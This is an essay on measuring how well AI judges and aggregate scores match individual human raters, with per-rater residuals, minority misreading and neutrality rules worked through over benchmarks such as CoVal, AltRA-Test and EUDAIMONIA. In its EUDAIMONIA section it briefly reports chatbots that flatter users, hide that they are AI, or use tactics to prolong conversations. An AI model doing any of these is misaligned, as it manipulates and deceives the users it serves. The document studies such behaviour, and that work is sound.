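*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that preserves more of what people wanted. It comes from OpenAI's collective alignment survey, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts that raise questions of values, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable material,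 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained, with an average of 15.4 criteria and about 17 participants per prompt.

The full version of CoVal keeps all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. If $n$ people rated a criterion, a response that satisfies it earns

$$\text{contribution} = \text{mean rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

The response's score is the sum of its contributions divided by the highest achievable sum. Before this division, a criterion contributes 10 if 16 people give it a mean rating of 5, or if only the participant who wrote it saw it and rated it 10. One participant's wish can therefore affect the score, but opposing wishes cancel out. If eight people rate "take a clear stance" at +8 and eight rate it at −8, it contributes nothing, although all 16 care about it.

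The core version is much shorter. With help from a language model and human reviewers, the researchers reworded every criterion so that satisfying it counted in a response's favour, and merged criteria with the same meaning. For each prompt, they then kept up to four mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95 percent of prompts have four. A response's core score is the share of these criteria it satisfies.

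For the basic income prompt, the full version includes a criterion asking for a clear, one-sided stance, while the core version asks for thorough pros and cons. No criterion in the core version therefore represents a participant who wanted a clear stance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

### Why the score matches the crowd better than a person

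To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. For a subset of 140 prompts, participants ranked three responses to each: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite that met more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers averaged each response's position across participants to get the crowd's ranking.

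The full score ordered 75 percent of pairs the same way the crowd did, and the core score 76 percent. Both matched an individual's choice only a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement with the crowd also depends on which responses people compare. On the survey's original responses, it was 61 percent for the full score and 58 percent for the core score.

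Much of the gap between 75 and 60 percent arises because participants disagree with each other. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which a participant sides with the crowd. If the score's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's dissents, then

$$\text{match with a participant} = 0.75a + 0.25(1-a)$$

This equals 61 percent when $a$ is 0.72. In that case, even a score that reproduced the crowd's ranking perfectly would match only 72 percent of individual choices. But $a$ may be lower, because the score probably makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. If people split evenly on every pair the score gets wrong, $a$ is about 0.61.

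The dissent could be noise, consistent difference or both. If $a$ is 0.72, we can't tell whether the dissent is all noise or all consistent difference until someone answers the same question twice.

| | Everyone shares the crowd's view but slips 28% of the time | Nobody slips, but 28% prefer the other response |
|---|---|---|
| A participant sides with the crowd | 72% | 72% |
| Two participants agree | 60% | 60% |
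| One participant gives the same answer twice | 60% | 100% |

Hitzig and colleagues plot how often two participants agreed, but they report no repeat judgements. The figure that Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks implies a slip rate of about 15 percent. If Hitzig's participants slipped at that rate, the correction from *The Disagreement Deconvolution* would give (0.72 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 81 percent, as the share whose settled preference matches the crowd's. Slips would then explain about 9 of the 28 points of dissent, and settled preferences the other 19. Ranking long chatbot responses may be harder than those other tasks, in which case slips would explain more. But for slips to explain all 28 points, participants would have to contradict themselves on 40 percent of repeat judgements.

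Even firm disagreement with the crowd doesn't prove that the score consistently misreads anyone. Everyone might differ from the crowd on a few unrelated prompts, or some people might regularly want a recommendation where the crowd wants balance. A match rate for each participant would do little to tell these cases apart, since 20 prompts give only 60 comparisons and a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points either way.

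The participants' own criteria offer a better test. The 685 returning participants saw only prompts they had worked on in the original survey, so the researchers could recalculate the score for each person using that person's ratings instead of the crowd's average. If the personal scores predicted the new rankings much better, much of the gap would come from consistent differences between people.

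### The Alternative Annotator Test

A judge's 60 or 75 percent agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often another person would agree with them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with the people it would replace.

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
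2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester calculates what share of the other people gave the same label as that person, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
3. The judge's result is the share of items on which it is at least as close to the others as the person is. The person's result is the share on which they are at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
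4. The judge wins if its result is significantly higher than the person's result minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The allowance is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts.
5. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the ten-rater example, a judge that copies the majority passes easily. It ties with each of the nine raters who agree, and the allowance makes each tie count as a win. Its clearest win is against the tenth rater, because it is at least as close to the other nine as she is on all 200 comments, while she is as close to them as the judge is on only 160. The judge's disagreement with her therefore counts in favor of replacing her.

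A judge that copies the tenth rater ties with her, but it is as close to the group as each of the other nine raters on only 80 percent of the comments. With an allowance of 0.10, it loses to all nine and fails. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this measure always gives the majority label, or the average for numerical ratings. For subjective tasks, they also propose a modified test that emphasizes minority opinions.

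The experiments tested six language models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a single dataset. On ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities rated.

### The AltRA-Test and the case for a shared signal

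The Alternative Annotator Test requires people to label many of the same items, which they often don't do in large projects. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by testing how agreement changes when the judge replaces one person.

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each item, without regard to who gave them.
2. Make a copy of this table in which the judge's label replaces one of the three human labels for each item.
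3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human table, $R_h$, and for the mixed table, $R_m$.
4. Calculate the change in agreement plus a margin. With three labels per item, this is

$$(R_m - R_h) + 0.1(1 - R_h)$$

5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in about 95 percent of the repeats.

The margin grows with human disagreement. If human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the mixed table's alpha may fall to 0.34. If human alpha is 0.90, the mixed table's alpha may fall only to 0.89. When people hardly agree, the margin is wide enough that random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

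They argue that most projects need only the judgement that raters share. A model learns from one target per item, and an evaluation marks answers against one target, so these projects aren't trying to preserve the variation between individuals. Accuracy against the majority label is hard to interpret because people don't match the majority perfectly either, whereas this test has a human benchmark. It also works on data that other tests can't handle, such as the seven of their 20 datasets that don't identify the raters.

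The argument is persuasive when a question has a right answer. People correctly identified the objects in one collection of photographs 94 percent of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But on a question such as whether a joke is toxic, the single target already favours the largest group of raters.

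Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on the 20 datasets, which cover text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35 percent). When the researchers tried up to five prompting methods and counted a pass with any of them, the total rose to 95 (47 percent), though more attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the judge increased agreement. The researchers say this may mean the judge is better than another person from the same pool, but a judge that sides with the majority would also increase agreement.

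### A judge can pass and still misread a minority

Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, each with its own correct label for every item. The split ranged from nine against one to five against five. A judge that followed the larger group passed at high rates, even when it made somewhat more random errors than the people did. When the larger group dominated, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the people did. This difference disappeared as the groups became equal in size. The researchers warn that a judge can therefore pass without being aligned with a smaller group.

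The same thing happens in the ten-rater example. Replacing one of three labels with the majority's view raises alpha from 0.92 to about 0.95, so the judge passes. Replacing it with the tenth rater's view lowers alpha to about 0.73, a drop far larger than the margin of 0.008.

For projects that want to represent different views, the researchers propose two variants of the test, one of which runs it separately within each group of raters. They applied this variant to the DICES conversations about chatbot safety, with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed the test when all raters were pooled: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed in the group of 22 Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

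The judge failed narrowly in these groups, and a failure means only that the test didn't show the judge was good enough. A judge with a 95 percent chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would pass in all of them only 51 percent of the time. The analysis also used all 123 recruits, including the 19 whom the DICES paper excluded for low-quality work.

The other variant doesn't need group labels. It tests for equivalence, so a judge fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. The majority-copying judge in the ten-rater example would fail, because it raises alpha by almost 0.03. But a judge that is more careful than people would fail too. In the simulations, switching to the equivalence rule with the same margin cut the pass rate for judges that made fewer errors than people from 98 to 3 percent. The variant also needs more data. With a slightly wider margin and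 300 items, judges exactly as error-prone as people passed only 52 percent of the time.

Random errors can also hide the fact that a judge copies the majority. Suppose the majority-copying judge also mislabels a random 2 percent of comments. It now disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other, so alpha hardly changes and the judge can pass the equivalence test if the sample is large enough. But it still disagrees with the tenth rater on about 39 of the 40 comments about her community.

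### Agreement by rater, by requirement and by community

Some benchmarks publish enough detail for readers to break down the pooled agreement figure. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or failing to disclose that they are AI. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 26 models on 3,147 checks each, producing about 82,000 verdicts. Human raters labelled 270 responses across two studies to validate the judge.

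In the first study, six people each labelled 30 responses, and two people labelled each response. The judge matched their labels 86.7 percent of the time, close to the 88.9 percent agreement between the people themselves. Huang and colleagues also report how often the judge matched each rater. On a yes/no question, whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them contradicts the judge. Readers can therefore also work out from the published figures how often each person was the only one of the two raters to disagree with the judge.

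| Rater | Match with the judge | Items on which only this rater contradicted the judge | Items on which both raters contradicted the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90.0% | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | 76.7% | 4 | 3 |
| A3 | 93.3% | 0 | 2 |
| A4 | 90.0% | 1 | 2 |
| A5 | 86.7% | 2 | 2 |
| A6 | 83.3% | 3 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 24 mismatches came from seven responses on which both people rejected the judge's verdict. These are more likely to be mistakes by the judge than personal differences between raters.

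A2 disagreed with the judge most often and was the only person to disagree four times, while A1, who rated the same responses, was never the only one. But 30 items are too few to conclude that A2 is being misread. If all six people had a true match rate of 86.7 percent, there would be about a 45 percent chance that at least one would score as low as A2. The table also doesn't show whether A2 found the judge too strict or too lenient.

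The second study covered 20 responses for each of nine requirements. For flattery, the two people agreed on 90 percent of the responses, but the judge matched their labels only 70 percent of the time, so it must have contradicted both people on five of the 20 responses. For expressing emotions, people agreed on only 85 percent of the responses, but the judge never contradicted both of them. The pooled match of 82.2 percent doesn't show this difference. The study also doesn't report agreement by rater, so we can't tell whether one person accounted for many of the mismatches.

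The raters in *EUDAIMONIA* belonged to the research group that had revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the group's own reading of the requirements. Outsiders might agree with the judge less. Using GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge changed the verdicts but left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 found that 79 percent of responses used tactics to prolong the conversation, while Claude, as the judge, found that 49 percent did.

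OpenAI's disclosure for CoVal covers far more participants, from many countries, but gives no match rate for each person or country. The researchers accounted for who gave each ranking when they calculated their margins of error, so they had the information for such a breakdown.

CulturalRiddles, another 2026 benchmark, reports agreement separately for each language community, with kappas from 0.65 to 0.98. A single average would hide the communities at the bottom of that range.

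## How to report residuals for each rater

Even a breakdown by language or requirement combines many people in each figure. Outsiders can break the figures down further only if the project releases enough information about its raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release.

| What the project releases | What an outsider can calculate |
|---|---|
| One label per item | How often a model matches the aggregated label |
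| The share of votes for each label | Also which items divided people |
| Every label, with an anonymous number for each rater | Also each rater's residuals |
| Every label, plus the raters' backgrounds | Also residuals by group |

In 2021, most projects released only one label per item. Prabhakaran and colleagues urged developers to release every rater's labels, include raters' backgrounds where they could do so responsibly, and document how they recruited raters and assigned items to them. Five years later, *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports that researchers still often release only aggregated labels or leave out raters' backgrounds.

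An evaluation of a model should publish something close to the kappas that Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated between each rater and the majority label. In their sentiment data, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had a kappa below 0.3. Each person had rated only about 40 texts, so some of the variation in kappa is due to chance.

### Scores that average over individuals

A project can collect every rater's labels and still publish a score that hides misread raters. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which AI systems predicted individual raters' labels on tasks such as detecting irony. For yes/no labels, the organisers used the average error rate:

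$$\text{AER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_{k=1}^{a_i}|t_{ik} - p_{ik}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $a_i$ is the number of raters who judged item $i$, $t_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s label and $p_{ik}$ is the system's prediction of it. The inner sum counts the raters whose labels the system got wrong on one item. Dividing by $a_i$ turns the count into a share, and the outer sum averages the shares over all items.

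No step in calculating the AER groups errors by rater. If thirty people judge every item and a system is wrong about each of them 12 percent of the time, the AER is 0.12. It is also 0.12 if the system is wrong 8 percent of the time about 24 of them and 28 percent of the time about the other six. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the errors.

On the irony data, the winning system had an AER of 0.289, compared with 0.316 for always giving the most common label. We can't tell from these figures whether the winner predicted dissenters any better. The competition also tested systems only on raters whose labels they had seen in training, so it did not show how well the systems would predict new raters' labels.

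*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tests models on people who did not supply the main training labels. It calculates F1 over all ratings, and separately for each person, each text and each trait, such as gender. In one test, the language model Mixtral judged whether tweets were offensive, with and without examples of the person's earlier ratings. Adding the examples barely changed the F1 over all ratings (from 0.538 to 0.531), but the average of the personal F1 scores fell from 0.495 to 0.398. That average doesn't show how the loss was distributed across people.

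The choice of metric can also change which model looks best. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five ways of representing raters in the same neural network. On sarcasm ratings, three different versions came first on average error, F1 and ROC AUC, though their average errors ranged only from 0.226 to 0.232. On irony, the version with the lowest error rate on the development data (0.318) had the highest on the competition's test data (0.353), so some of the differences in ranking are probably noise. A developer who chooses the metric after seeing the results can pick a flattering one, so it is better to name the metric in advance.

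### Using residuals to correct group averages

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, use residuals to correct a language model's estimate of how a group would rate a collection of texts. They call the method Perspective-Driven Inference. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat\theta_g = \bar m_g + \bar r_g$$

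where $\bar m_g$ is the model's average rating and $\bar r_g$ is the group's average raw residual on a sample that people have rated. If the model's average offensiveness rating is 2.0 and people over 50 rate the sampled comments 0.4 lower than the model does, the estimate for that group is 1.6.

The method also uses a random first sample to train a program that predicts the size of the model's error from a rater's demographics. The project then collects more ratings from groups with large predicted errors and corrects for this uneven sampling in the final calculation.

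Mehrotra and colleagues tested Perspective-Driven Inference on the offensiveness of Reddit comments, with a budget of 200 human ratings. GPT-5.2's uncorrected estimates for people aged 50 and over were off by 25 to 28 percentage points, and the error was largest when the prompt told the model to adopt a demographic persona. Perspective-Driven Inference reduced the error to 5.2 points. Correcting the model with randomly sampled ratings reduced it to 5.6 points, and its average error across three age groups was lower (3.9 points, compared with 6.0). Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the model with human ratings, rather than from how the method chose raters.

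Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the targeting has another weakness because it sends more work to groups whose members disagree with each other, even if the model gets their average right. A group average can't identify a misread rater, but large group residuals suggest where to look for one.

### A procedure for a single evaluation

I propose combining these ideas in the following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole.

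1. Have all raters judge a shared set of items, and repeat some of the items after a delay.
2. Publish the headline figure together with the distribution of raters' match rates and the average for the lowest tenth.
3. Publish each rater's raw residuals with their signs.
4. Publish adjusted residuals with 95 percent intervals.
5. Look for patterns in half of the items and check whether they recur in the other half.
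6. List the items on which the misread raters' residuals cluster.
7. Ask those raters for their reasons.

In an invented example, a model judge grades 100 chatbot responses as respectful (1) or not (0) and passes 80 of them. Thirty people grade the same responses, and the developer reports that the judge agrees with people 88 percent of the time.

| | Each of 24 raters | Each of 6 raters | Average of all 30 |
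|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the judge | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| Responses the rater rejects and the judge passes | 4 | 26 | 8.4 |
| Responses the rater passes and the judge rejects | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Mean raw residual | 0 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Responses the rater finds respectful | 80 | 56 | 75.2 |

### What a shared set costs

Having thirty people grade every response takes a lot of time. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, assumes 25 judgements per rater-hour. At that rate, the 3,000 judgements in the example take 120 rater-hours, compared with 12 for three raters per response. Having each rater grade 20 responses a second time adds 24 rater-hours.

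Only part of an evaluation needs a shared set of responses that every rater judges. If a developer already collects three ratings for each of 10,000 responses, having thirty raters each judge a shared set of 100 adds 10 percent to the number of ratings. Ignoring who gave each rating can make an evaluation seem to need fewer ratings than it does. In a simulation on toxicity data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, detecting a difference in accuracy between two models took 500 ratings when the simulation sampled raters separately for each comment, and 2,500 when it kept the raters of each batch together.

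A smaller shared set takes less work to grade but is less able to show which raters are being misread. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about indirect disclosures of self-harm, three clinicians and three peer-support practitioners labelled the same 30 cases, and the researchers compare AI responses with each practitioner's perspective separately. If the thirty raters in the example had graded only 30 responses and the judge's true match rate were 88 percent for all of them, the chance that its measured match rate would be 72 percent or less for at least one rater would be about one in five.

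Collecting more ratings from the same people can't replace recruiting more people. Six raters out of thirty is 20 percent, but even if the thirty are a random sample of users, the true share could be from about 10 to 37 percent. Longer sessions would not narrow that range. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a fixed number of raters, models that learn personal preferences retain some error however many examples each person provides.

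### From a low match rate to a pattern

If the judge's true match rate were 88 percent for everyone, the standard error on 100 responses would be 3.25 points. The match rate for each of the six raters is 16 points below 88 percent, or about 4.9 standard errors. A given rater's match rate would be that low by luck about once in 80,000 evaluations.

The lowest tenth of thirty raters is three people, and here they average 72 percent. Even if all thirty raters were identical, chance would put some below the rest, and the lowest three would average about 83 percent. The developer should report that figure alongside the actual one. The developer should also report the full distribution, because the lowest tenth includes only half of the six affected raters.

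The signed residuals show that the judge is too generous by the six raters' standard. It rates 80 percent of the chatbot's responses as respectful, while each of the six rates 56 percent as respectful. Someone who shares their view would object to more than four in ten responses.

The signs of the residuals don't rule out carelessness, because the judge passed four times as many responses as it rejected, so a careless rater has more chances to reject a passed response than to pass a rejected one. A rater who guessed on about half of the responses would also match the judge about 72 percent of the time, with around 21 residuals of −1 and 7 of +1. But she would often contradict herself on the repeated items, and her rejections would be spread across all subjects.

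Now suppose that 40 of the responses are about religion. Each of the six raters rejects 22 of these although the judge passes them. On the other 60 responses, each rejects four that the judge passes and passes two that it rejects. The mean raw residual is −0.55 on religion and −0.03 on everything else. When everyone has rated the same items, a rough adjusted residual is the difference between the two:

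$$-0.55 - (-0.03) = -0.52$$

For one rater, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.69 to −0.34. Someone who was strict about everything would have rejected about 10 responses on religion and 16 on other subjects, and had an adjusted residual near zero. The other 24 raters all accept the 22 disputed responses, so these aren't just borderline cases.

If the developer estimates a rater's strictness from all 100 responses, the estimate includes part of the rater's pattern on religion. This shrinks the adjusted residual on religion to −0.31 and creates a spurious +0.21 on the other subjects. When raters have judged different items, a Rasch model with a term for each subject is better than subtraction.

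### Checking the pattern and asking about it

Anyone who tries enough subjects will find one on which some rater looks misread. To guard against this, the developer splits the responses into two halves before looking at the residuals, with 20 responses on religion in each. After noticing the pattern in one half, they calculate the adjusted residual in the other. If each of the six rejects 11 of the 20 there too, the adjusted residual is again −0.52, with a wider interval, from −0.76 to −0.27, that still excludes zero.

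The next step is to read the disputed responses. Suppose the six raters all reject the same 22 responses, each of which treats the user's faith as a problem to manage. In one, a user asks how to plan meals around a religious fast, and the chatbot first questions whether fasting is sensible. Five raters explain that this talks down to believers. The sixth says she had no objection herself but was trying to guess what a strict believer would dislike. She misunderstood the task, so the developer has evidence that five raters are being misread and should ask the sixth to grade the responses again.

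The developer should also ask some of the other 24 for their reasons. Otherwise only the dissenters have to justify themselves, and nobody learns why most people accept the responses.

Larger projects can sort reasons into categories. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers to political questions and explained what they liked or disliked. The researchers used language models and manual coding to identify 22 common reasons for disliking an answer, such as generic talking points or a focus on some groups and not others, and measured how often each occurred.

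In the invented report, the developer could replace "88 percent agreement" with the following entry:

> The judge agrees with 24 of the 30 raters on 92 percent of responses and with the other six on 72 percent. Those six all reject the same 22 responses about religion, which the judge passes. Five of them say these responses talk down to believers, and the sixth misunderstood the task. The pattern recurred on held-out responses.

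### Privacy

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing individual labels under random identifiers usually carries little risk. The argument is about medical data, where most raters are professionals who have given informed consent. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about whether faces look alike, replaces each worker's account number with a random one. It also includes the raters' ages, nationalities, ancestry and gender identities, which they agreed to make public.

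*When the Majority is Wrong* warns that combining demographic details can identify people. Suppose a project records five age bands, three genders and four religions, which makes 60 combinations. If each of thirty raters is equally likely to have any combination, about 18 will be the only person with theirs. A colleague who knows that one of them took part could then look up all of that person's answers. Orlikowski and colleagues add that knowing more about raters is sometimes irrelevant to the task and may violate their privacy. The procedure doesn't need demographics to find a misread rater, so a developer can publish each rater's residuals without demographics and report group figures separately.

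Raters' written reasons are more likely to identify them than their labels are. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after redacting some details. Twenty-four of the scientists mentioned published work, and AI models with web search identified the publications in six cases. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Scientists describing their own papers are unusually easy to trace, but a rater who explains an objection by describing her congregation or illness may also be easy to trace. I would therefore publish counts of reasons by category and quote raters only with their specific consent.

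### Bad faith, filters and gaming

Repeat items catch careless raters but not dishonest ones. Someone who wants to make a chatbot look bad can reject every response about religion, then reject the repeats too. Residuals don't show a rater's motives, and raters can lie in their written reasons. This is one reason to check whether newly recruited raters show the same pattern, and not to change a judge automatically whenever a residual appears.

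Projects still need to exclude raters who click at random. They should set the rules in advance and base them on behaviour such as answering implausibly fast or often contradicting themselves, never on disagreement with other raters. They should also publish the results with and without the excluded raters. In the example, dropping the six as "low quality" would raise the headline figure from 88 to 92 percent and the lowest tenth from 72 to 92 percent, without any change to the judge.

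If the lowest tenth becomes a target, developers could also raise it by padding the shared set with easy items, which raises match rates without removing any residuals. Publishing the counts alongside the percentages makes the padding visible. A developer could also tune the judge on the shared set until it gets those responses right. To prevent this, an outside body could keep some of the items secret and regularly bring in new raters. Lo and colleagues separate training raters from test users, which serves a similar purpose.

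### Reporting a residual is not the same as acting on it

A developer doesn't have to act on a residual. Lo and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that knowing how white supremacists view hate speech might be informative, but training a model on their labels would harm the people they target. Likewise, in evaluation, a developer can report that a judge consistently disagrees with such raters without changing the judge.

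Xu and Jurgens criticise fairness evaluations, including *PERSEVAL*, for reporting gaps between people without specifying what outcome would be fair. A table of residuals has the same limitation, so a developer who publishes one still has to choose and defend a decision rule.

In the thirty-rater example, suppose the developer can change the judge's verdict on any of the 22 disputed responses. Each change raises the match rate of the six raters by one point and lowers the other 24 raters' match rate by one point, so the average over all thirty falls by 0.6 points.

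| Decision rule | Verdicts changed | Match with the 24 | Match with the six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| Require at least 75% for every group | 3 | 89% | 75% | 86.2% |
| Make the match rates equal | 10 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Follow the six on all disputed responses | 22 | 70% | 94% | 74.8% |

Following the majority gives the best average agreement but doesn't help the six raters. Requiring a minimum level of agreement for every group protects them and does little harm to the others. Running the AltRA-Test separately in each group rests on the same idea. But if the responses share the same fault, changing only three or ten of the 22 verdicts makes no sense, because the judge would then treat similar cases differently to reach a target.

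A developer who can rewrite the chatbot's responses has more options. A reply that first answers the question about fasting and ends with a brief mention of health might seem respectful to all thirty raters.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes choosing such responses on controversial topics by maximum equal approval. Under this rule, as many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share who say so should be the same on every side.

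Stray and colleagues (2026) define it more formally and measure approval of the answer in general. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two sides' average approval. Their rule first discards any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining answers, it picks the one with the smallest gap $|s_1 - s_2|$. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally could win.

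The researchers tested the rule on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for answers by GPT-5.4.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
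| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default, with minimal instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues. Both sides scored it nearly as high as an answer that argued their own case. This is encouraging evidence that a better response can reduce a conflict that no verdict could resolve. But average approval of the balanced answers was lukewarm, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree". Balanced answers also worked less well on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

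Equal averages can still hide people on either side who are being misread. In 4 percent of cases, a participant's average score for a balanced answer was 0.25 or lower. One participant rejected the balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought there was no legitimate second side. Each person rated only four answers, so the data can't show whether the same people are unhappy every time.

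Strict equality can also lower one side's approval a lot while barely raising the other's. Suppose one answer has approval of 0.90 and 0.60 from the two sides, and another has 0.58 and 0.61. Maximum equal approval selects the second answer, which lowers one side's approval by 0.32 and raises the other's by 0.01. Maximin, which maximises the approval of the less satisfied side, selects the first. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules can differ when there are few answers to choose from, although the rules gave similar results on their data.

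Both rules give each side the same weight, whatever its size. This protects a religious minority like the one in the example, but it would equally protect a small group that objects to any respectful treatment of that minority. Stray and colleagues mention making approval proportional to the number of people on each side, which would give both groups less weight. Developers who use any of these rules therefore have to decide which groups count as sides, and they should publish that decision and their reasons next to the residuals.
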